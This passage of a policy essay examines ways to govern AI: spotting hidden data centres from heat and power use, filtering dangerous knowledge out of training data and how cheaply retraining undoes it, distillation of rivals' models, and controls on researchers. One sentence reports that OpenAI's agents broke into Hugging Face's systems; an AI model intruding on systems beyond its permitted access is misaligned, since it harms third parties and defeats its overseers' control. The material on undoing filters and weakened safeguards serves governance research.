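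Infrared cameras can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, photographed xAI's Memphis site from the air and counted 35 gas turbines. The city's mayor said that only 15 were on, but thermal images taken in April showed at least 33 giving off heat. This method does not require the company's permission, and it would also work on a site whose turbines are not connected to the public grid.

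None of this identifies a model. A bitcoin mine of the same size also needs a large power supply and rows of fans, and several companies have converted such mines for AI. Heat from an aluminium works or a steel mill could hide a data centre inside it. Malaysia's search for illegal bitcoin miners suggests that detection can find many hidden sites, but often late. The authorities looked for unusual electricity consumption and flew drones with thermal cameras, and they found nearly 14,000 premises. Although each was far smaller than the cluster for a large training run, many ran for some time before anyone caught them, and the state utility lost about $1.1 billion of electricity to such miners between 2020 and 2025.

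Rapid changes in a data centre's power use might reveal that it is training a model. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their demand rises and falls in unison. Meta's engineers reported that this caused swings of tens of megawatts while they trained Llama 3. A chatbot's load is smoother from second to second, so fine enough meter readings could sometimes be used to distinguish the two. However, the signal may fade even if nobody is trying to hide training, because the swings can damage grid equipment, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have worked on smoothing them with batteries, software and changes to the chips.

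Researchers have studied how states could use such evidence to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite images and energy monitoring among the methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. They put data centre inspections and reporting by chips in other groups, because both depend on access to the machines and the suspected state has to permit inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what happens inside a known site. It proposes six largely independent checks, based on security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, including whistleblowers. Some of the devices do not exist yet.

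Satellite images and power records can direct inspectors to a building, and the inspectors can then find out what runs there. This works best for the largest training runs. Repeating Grok 4's training run in nine months would take about 75 megawatts, the average use of some 60,000 American homes, and a state would struggle to hide that for long. The 760 H100s that Chinese companies may rent without an American licence need only about 1.1 megawatts, no more than a large office building, so satellite images and electricity bills would be unlikely to draw attention to them.

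## Can control of training data keep specific abilities out of a model?

A government could try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by controlling its training data, because a language model trained on no text about a subject usually has little knowledge of it. Such a control would target one particular danger, which is unusual for a control applied early in development. Limits on chips or electricity treat a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory alike, but the two laboratories' models may learn from different data.

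### Permission, disclosure and removal

Copyright, privacy law and licences limit what a developer may obtain. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its Claude models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Such rules protect owners and private individuals, so they are poorly suited to keeping dangerous abilities out of a model. The genetic sequence of a virus in a public database generally has no copyright, and a developer that buys a virology textbook can train on it as it can on any other book.

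Disclosure rules give outsiders a rough idea of what went into a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. California has required a similar summary since January 2026. These summaries mainly help copyright owners check whether a developer used their work. If a summary lists a large archive of scientific papers, a regulator still cannot tell whether the developer used the few hundred worrying ones, but it does know to ask the developer about them.

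Rules on removing training data are based on its content. China's standard for public chatbots directs developers to sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the state. Developers who filter out weapons knowledge also select data by content, but they have to find much rarer material.

### Why a small body of data is easier to guard

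Governments cannot realistically withhold text in general, because several large collections of web text that researchers use to train models are free to download.

Access to specialised data can be easier to control. The results of a long series of laboratory experiments may have cost millions to produce and be held by one institution, which can decide who sees them until they are published. Such data can also matter more than the size of a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared two models that pick out objects in photographs. The one with 170 million weights scored 81.7 on a standard test, while a general model with 3 billion weights scored 73.4. A regulator that watches only the largest training runs would miss the smaller model, but one that also watches for requests for the data might notice it.

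Scientists already work with restricted data. GISAID, the database laboratories use to share influenza and Covid genomes, is open only to registered users who accept its terms. The US National Institutes of Health releases many human genetic datasets only to researchers whose projects it has approved. A government could require similar checks for the most dangerous pathogen data, and they would burden only the people who request those data.

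That burden could still be serious in an epidemic. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. A month-long approval process would have delayed that work by a month.

### How one team filtered its training data

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a language model that lacked the biology a weapon-maker would need. As a fairly harmless substitute for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons, together with 24,453 related scientific documents.

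A language model first listed telltale terms from those documents. A simple program then searched all the training data for the terms. About 92% of documents contained few enough of them to pass without further review. The remaining 8% could go to a small classifier, which judged whether a document was about the dangerous topics or merely shared their vocabulary. The team had trained this classifier on about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts. The screening took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

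The team made a strict filter and a milder one. The strict filter removed everything the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. The milder filter did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the last stage, when the model learns from a smaller set of more specialised text. The models had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, and the team trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a four-hundredth of the EU's threshold.

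It was hard to test whether the models lacked the knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that did not show the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated after training with circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics.

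The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general ability when tested on 53 subjects outside the filtered area, on everyday physical reasoning and on understanding long passages. These standard tests could still miss subtler damage.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on the biology documents, as anyone who downloads a model's weights could do. This training ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and used about 300 million tokens. Other researchers have needed a few hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards that were added after training. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much further training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

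In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of 10,000 steps would cost about $50 in rented chips, and they interpret the experiment as showing that a run of this length can recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap and expect good data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering data and restricting access to it therefore depend on each other. Filtering may be a real barrier if few people can obtain the removed material, but it adds only a small expense for someone retraining the model if the material is free to download.

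### A filtered model can still read

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still understand information it is given, even if it did not learn that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

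O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person can also read it. That seems too optimistic about beginners, who may find a paper and not understand it. A model that explains the paper, connects it with others and answers follow-up questions gives them more than a search engine does, even if its training data contained nothing on the subject.

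A company that keeps its model on its own servers could put the same weakness to use. It could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only when a verified vaccine researcher logs in. This would be far more precise than refusing biology questions from all users, but it would work only as well as the checks on who is a researcher.

### Proteins and genomes

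Filtering may be especially suited to specialised biological models, because their developers know which organisms their data come from. The training data for Evo 2, the DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, but included those of viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3's developers left many viral proteins out of the training data for the version of the protein model they published, ESM3-open. They reported that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

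Others have since trained Evo 2 further on the kinds of genome that were filtered out of its original training data, and improved some of its abilities. That experiment could not show how much of the filter's effect had disappeared, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison in October 2026. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. Their strictest filter removed 4.8% of the entries. In one test, they compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from training. For all other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the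 filter.

The filter was therefore precise, but further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this training cost less than $80 and, by the usual formula, used less than half a percent of the computing needed for the original training. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding the sequences because most are public.

They also found that removing some families of virus had little effect on the models' performance on other families. The models did not work out the missing families from the rest, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict such data. Bloomfield and others proposed controls on dangerous pathogen data earlier in 2026, and the small effect on other families suggests that such controls would not interfere with most other research. But the controls would have to cover each family of concern and would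 do little about sequences that are already public.

The evidence has gaps. Most of the measured loss was in retroviruses, and several other virus families had almost none. The team trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. They measured how well the models predict proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a risk of harm.

### Would filtering work on the largest models?

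Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They did not have the resources to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep the rest of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and passages inside them. With passages hidden, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With documents deleted, the figure was about one thirtieth. The model trained with passages hidden scored around chance on two medical examinations and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

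| Experiment | Weights in the models | Removed from training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text on biology close to weapons | Resisted 10,000 steps of retraining; no apparent general loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical text | Effect grew with size; near chance on medical exams |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Effect grew with size; under $80 to undo |

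The trend with size is encouraging, but the models tested are far smaller than those that worry governments. The largest Llama 3.1 has 59 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on 28 times as much text. Very large models may also be better at piecing together a fact that no single document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies that found models surprisingly able to do this, and it treats whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that has passed a filter as an open question.

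Several leading companies have said they filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A proper test on a leading model would require a second training run that differed only in its data, and few companies would pay for that. Filtering will probably make a large model worse at recalling specialised facts, but it is unknown whether it would keep such a model from giving serious help with a weapon.

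### Rare facts and general skills

Filtering works best when an ability depends on facts that appear in few documents. A model cannot easily infer the result of an obscure experiment, and removing the few papers that report it barely affects the model's other abilities.

Filtering training data works badly for tendencies, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. Two groups found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation: insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and refuse it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes knowledge in fields such as science, which can be kept out of models fairly robustly, from simple tendencies such as toxicity. However,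 lacking knowledge of a subject does not seem to stop a model from learning to refuse questions about it well. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one.

Hacking is probably a bad candidate for filtering, although none of the three experiments tested it. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one. A developer could remove attack manuals and published attack code, which might hinder beginners, but a model that reads code well could still find new flaws. To remove that skill, the developer would have to filter out much of the programming text, and the model would lose one of its most valuable uses. Persuasion and planning present the same difficulty, since a model can learn them from novels, speeches and business plans.

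Biological weapons fall in between. Some of the necessary knowledge is rare, some is in university textbooks, and some is practical laboratory skill that people seldom write down. The WMDP-Bio benchmark measures factual knowledge, so a model that fails it may still help with the parts that depend on general science.

### What filtering errors cost

A filter can miss dangerous documents and remove harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, 50,000 of 500 million documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 47,500 dangerous documents and about 5 million harmless ones, so less than 1% of the documents it removes are dangerous.

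Mistakenly filtering out harmless documents is less worrying than mistakenly refusing to sell chips to a harmless buyer, who may have to close a business as a result. A model that loses 1% of its training text will hardly change if the losses are spread evenly across subjects, but they rarely are. The harmless documents that resemble dangerous ones are about vaccines, infections and laboratory safety, so doctors and public health agencies would notice the effects first.

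With the milder filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword search flagged 9.4% of the specialised documents in the last stage of training, and a classifier then labelled almost half of those acceptable. A developer that relied on keywords alone would have thrown these documents away. Rathi and Radford reduced this waste by hiding passages instead of deleting documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less harm to the models' grasp of biology.

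The 2,500 dangerous documents that slip through in the example may matter more, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scraps of it in English web pages. A stricter filter misses fewer dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could be effective if they set it strictly and trained for long enough. A classifier that works well in English may still overlook the same information in Russian or Korean.

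Even if a filter works perfectly, a would-be weapon-maker can use a model from a developer that did not filter its training data. If such a model is nearly as capable as the filtered ones and its weights are public, other developers' filtering achieves little.

### Answers taken from a rival's model

A developer can also get training data from a competitor's model. Developers normally use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 American companies accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a huge scale without permission.

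In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

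The American government made similar accusations that September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. On 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026), OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

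DeepSeek's researchers had denied an earlier version of the charge during peer review of the company's R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train the base model could have contained such output by accident. Ruberry's short report includes no reply from Moonshot. The numbers come from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the accusers either compete with these companies or want stricter rules for them. Computer Weekly points out that many people have accused the American developers themselves of training on others' work without permission.

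If the allegations are broadly true, distillation weakens chip controls, because the answers from a rival's model give a Chinese developer some of the benefit of computing done in America. The agencies say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, so a developer can do more with the chips it is allowed.

A developer that uses distillation still needs many chips for the long first stage of training. Assuming about 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek's V3 learned from. Distillation probably helps most in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks and a few good examples can make a large difference. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports. Nobody outside Z.ai can say how much of that ability came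 from American models, from its own research or from chips.

Anthropic argues that models made in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible for refusals, because a student model learns to refuse only if the answers it is trained on include refusals. The effects of filtering may survive better, because a model cannot pass on information it lacks. A small experiment that Rathi and Radford cite supports this. Researchers trained a new model on the answers of one whose knowledge they had suppressed, and the new model resembled one trained only on harmless data. But a company that distils a rival's model can still get the missing facts elsewhere.

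Copyright gives developers little protection, because American law does not recognise it in machine-written text with no human author. Developers rely mainly on their terms of service and on closing accounts. Rules that push companies to serve more customers, such as the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum, would also give rivals more opportunities to collect answers.

### What an outside regulator can check

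A regulator can read a developer's published summary of its training data, demand the documents behind it and question the staff, but none of this proves that the summary is complete. In the case about pirated books, authors sued Anthropic, and the evidence the company had to hand over showed that it had downloaded over seven million pirated copies. Anthropic would probably not have disclosed this in a voluntary summary.

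An inspector with access to the data itself could run an independent filter over it. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, screening the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would take 80 H100s about six weeks, which a government could afford. Random samples would provide much weaker evidence. In the invented example, 2,500 dangerous documents remained among some 495 million, so an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none.

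It is harder to prove that the developer trained the model only on the data it discloses. A dishonest developer could present a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data among the field's unsolved problems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that auditing of training data, including reliable records of where it came from, remains significantly underdeveloped.

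A regulator may therefore learn more from the finished model. It could ask the model questions about the forbidden subject, then train a copy on a little of the missing material and see how quickly it improves. If the copy becomes proficient after a few dozen examples, the knowledge was probably already in the model. If it needs as much training as a model that never saw the subject, the filter probably worked. This test requires access to the weights, and a more skilful attacker might still draw out something that the inspectors missed. The test also comes after training, when an order to retrain on cleaner data would be very expensive.

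## Can AI be governed through the people who build it?

Engineers keep what they know, including how to build the next model, even when a developer filters a subject out of a model's training data. Relatively few people can advance the leading models, so governing AI through them looks efficient. A government can decide which experts enter the country, stop experts from leaving, forbid them to work for certain employers, bind them to secrecy, limit what they study, or pay them to do something else. Governments have tried all six, though the best examples of the last two come from outside AI.

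| Lever | Case | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Visas | US charge of $100,000 on new H-1B work visas | Proclamations and court rulings |
| Limits on leaving | China's travel approvals for AI staff, 2026 | Unnamed sources; a published regulation covers related exit bans |
| Bans on foreign work | US rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking, 2022 | Published rule; press reports of its effects |
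| Secrecy duties | Conviction of a former Google engineer, 2026 | Criminal trial |
| Limits on research | US pause in funding risky virus experiments, 2014–2017 | Official notices |
| Paying experts | Grants to former Soviet weapons scientists, from 1994 | An audit and a survey |

### Who may come in

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. In September 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 charge on new visas. It applied mainly to people hired from abroad, as Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* explains, and foreign students already in the country could generally switch to an H-1B without it. A laboratory could therefore still hire a Chinese doctoral student from Stanford without paying the charge, but would have to pay it to hire one from Tsinghua.

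Trump has extended the $100,000 H-1B fee to September 2027, but courts in Massachusetts and California have blocked it. Employers did not have to pay it as of October, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The government has appealed and has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making.

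Courts have also blocked restrictions on foreign students. Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) reports that in November one judge struck down fixed limits, generally four years, on how long they can stay, and another suspended guidance against elective internships. Meanwhile, Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has stopped handling an early step towards permanent residence for eight companies, including Microsoft and Adobe.

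Unlike the legal position, the effect on AI is not well documented. Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* puts new H-1B approvals for Indians at about 57,000 in the last fiscal year, 28% fewer than in fiscal 2024. That figure covers every occupation, and much of the fall probably reflects outsourcing companies sending fewer engineers to clients. Leading AI researchers can often use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, and the fee does not apply to it.

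None of these measures targets dangerous AI work. A 2020 proclamation came closer by barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Officials mostly had to judge applicants by their university, so many of those refused were presumably ordinary students.

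Refusing visas also does little about people who never apply. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the Chinese company's researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Refusals can also deprive the host country of many skilled researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

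### Who may leave

China has introduced two kinds of travel restriction in 2026, and the evidence for them differs in quality.

The first is China's system of travel approvals. Some engineers at private AI companies already had to report foreign trips. Now some founders, researchers and executives, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, need permission to travel, according to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. Officials reportedly consider a person's importance to China's AI ambitions as well as their employer or rank, but they have published no criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

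All of this comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The other two outlets repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. Bloomberg's account is detailed and has been consistent over several months, so it is credible that the system exists. The system's size and how often officials say no are much less certain.

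The second restriction is a published regulation, in force since 15 September. The regulation, translated in Xinhua's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The technology clause sets no maximum length for a ban, whereas bans for other offences, such as passport fraud, last six months to three years. Officials need not tell people that they are banned, or why, if doing so could affect national security.

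Unlike the travel approvals, which apply to people who have done nothing wrong, the regulation requires a violation, but its terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases.

The best-known exit bans came before the regulation. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese planning commission summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and questioned them, and officials then told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to three people who spoke to the Financial Times.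 Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* reports that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

On 27 April the commission ordered the parties to undo the sale. In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* carried the company's statement that it was separating from Meta to satisfy regulators. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again under its founding team, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

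China therefore removed the company from Meta's control. It may not have needed the exit bans to do so, because the order alone might have been enough. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team by April (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*), and China could not recover whatever they had explained to their new colleagues.

The bans may also drive people away. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start, and Tom's Hardware suggests that ambitious engineers may leave before officials put them on the list. It is plausible that people would avoid the bans this way, and it would be a problem for Beijing because those with the best prospects abroad would go first. Nobody has published figures showing that this is happening.

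### Whom they may work for, and what they may tell

In October 2022, alongside its first controls on AI chips, the United States barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so the rule applied to Americans working at Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

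Companies responded quickly to the rule. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. A year later Washington exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now applies mainly to those employed by Chinese companies. They can escape it by changing nationality, because it doesn't cover Chinese citizens living in China. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, though he may have had other reasons for the change.

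The departures are well documented, but their effect on Chinese chipmaking is not. SMIC still made an advanced phone processor for Huawei in 2023, and the effect of losing American engineers is hard to isolate because Chinese chipmakers lost access to American machines and parts at the same time.

Secrecy duties let people work where they like but limit what they take with them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese companies. Copying files leaves evidence that a prosecutor can show a jury, but there is no such evidence when an engineer remembers that a training method failed and quietly steers a new employer away from it.

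California also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so methods spread between the leading American laboratories when people change jobs. Stricter secrecy could slow this, but it might also silence people who want to warn the public. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in 2024 after press reports. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

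### What they may study

A training-compute threshold becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train capable models with less compute. Barnett therefore argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require a government to restrict some research too. Ideally, it would restrict only work that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over many sites. The government would keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

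No government is known to have tried this with general AI research. The United States set a partial precedent from October 2014 to December 2017, when it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them. It was reasonably precise because the experiments needed particular viruses, laboratories and public money, but it did not bind scientists with private or foreign funding.

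An AI experiment may need only a rented cluster. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a harmless one, so interviewers would have to predict what a result might lead to. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and Barnett adds that states may be no more willing to let inspectors into classified research programmes than into military data centres. However, a secret programme would have trouble recruiting well-known people without anyone noticing their absence.

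Free countries also protect publication. In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article drew largely on public sources. Six months later a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case.

Even private bodies struggle to decide whom to exclude. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, banned papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions because it thought the law required this. Gordon writes that Chinese organisations called for a boycott and the conference quickly reversed the ban, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. A lasting ban would have affected many authors whose work had no military use, and would have encouraged Chinese companies to keep their methods to themselves.

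### Paying experts to do something else

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994, it paid these scientists to do civilian research, to keep them from selling their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so. This is moderate evidence for the grant programme, because the survey measured intentions rather than actions and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest to begin with.

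At least one related programme was poorly targeted. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed a sample of projects run by the Energy Department in 2007 and found that more than half of the scientists the department paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. However, an unnecessary grant does much less harm than an unnecessary travel ban, because it wastes money but still pays for some civilian science.

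The approach would cost far more in AI. A Russian physicist in 1994 could live on a few hundred dollars a month, whereas Meta has reportedly offered bonuses of $100 million (Tom's Hardware). Paying a hypothetical 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, which a large state could afford, but matching a $100 million offer to each would cost $100 billion. Grants would appeal mainly to people who already had doubts about their work, and the laboratories could replace them.

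### A named person and an unknown effect

In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of communism. It kept him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China in 1955 as part of a diplomatic deal. He went on to lead China's missile programme. The government had identified the right person, and the loss of clearance and the travel ban applied only to him, but it still misjudged what he would do and how much he would matter.

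AI researchers present the same problem. Losing one of them delays a laboratory by roughly

delay = time needed to replace what the person knew − warning the laboratory had

An employee's departure may cause no delay if three colleagues know the same method, but it might cause months of delay if only that employee understood why the last training run kept failing. An outside official can read the employee's job title and publications but usually can't tell which case applies. A manager may not know either until the employee has gone.

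A list of names is also less precise than it looks. Suppose China requires travel approval from 500 people, of whom 25 would otherwise take valuable knowledge abroad (both numbers are invented). Each restriction applies to the person officials intended, but precision is only 5%, because the other 475 people had no such plans. Breadth is even harder to estimate. If the list misses one engineer who knows the most important method, that engineer can undo much of its effect in a single conversation abroad.

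A government's list of important AI researchers may omit people who will matter next year. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described building his team largely from recent graduates and doctoral students. Officials who selected researchers by reputation in 2023 would have missed most of them. Barnett's relatively small group includes only people who can advance the frontier now, and it gains members whenever a laboratory trains a talented newcomer, so its small size helps governments less than it seems to.

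Evading controls on people also differs from smuggling chips, because an engineer can share a method without giving it up. Once the method has been shared, a government cannot get it back by finding the engineer.

Individual rights limit how far governments can control the people who build AI. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, with narrow exceptions that include national security. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The US Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that the State Department could not refuse passports because of people's beliefs and associations. A free government can still prosecute theft, demand secrecy from those with security clearances and refuse visas to foreigners. But a serious attempt to control expertise would need broader measures, such as forbidding citizens to study mathematics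 or take jobs abroad, and a free government would have great difficulty imposing them.

### When staff refuse

AI researchers are scarce, which makes governments want to control them but also gives them power over their employers. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

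The protest changed Google, but the Pentagon found other contractors. Palantir now supplies the best-known Maven system, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. It had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, so organised protest had become riskier for employees.

Staff do not always want more caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The threat forced the board to bring him back within five days, even though the board had been set up to put the company's mission before its profits.

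"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, directed staff pressure at the speed of AI development, a larger target than a single contract. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

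It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. That same July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave executives their own reasons to worry. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller step than slowing down. Employees risk far less by signing a letter than by resigning, so signatures alone are weak evidence that a company would lose people if it did not slow down.

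Governments cannot order employees to apply this kind of pressure, but they can protect those who do. A law against retaliation places little burden on companies that are doing no harm, and employees may know about a danger long before an inspector does. However, this pressure will not arise at every company, because staff who are loyal or afraid will not protest and will make few reports.

### When models do the research

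All of these measures assume that building better AI takes scarce people. The laboratories say that this is changing.

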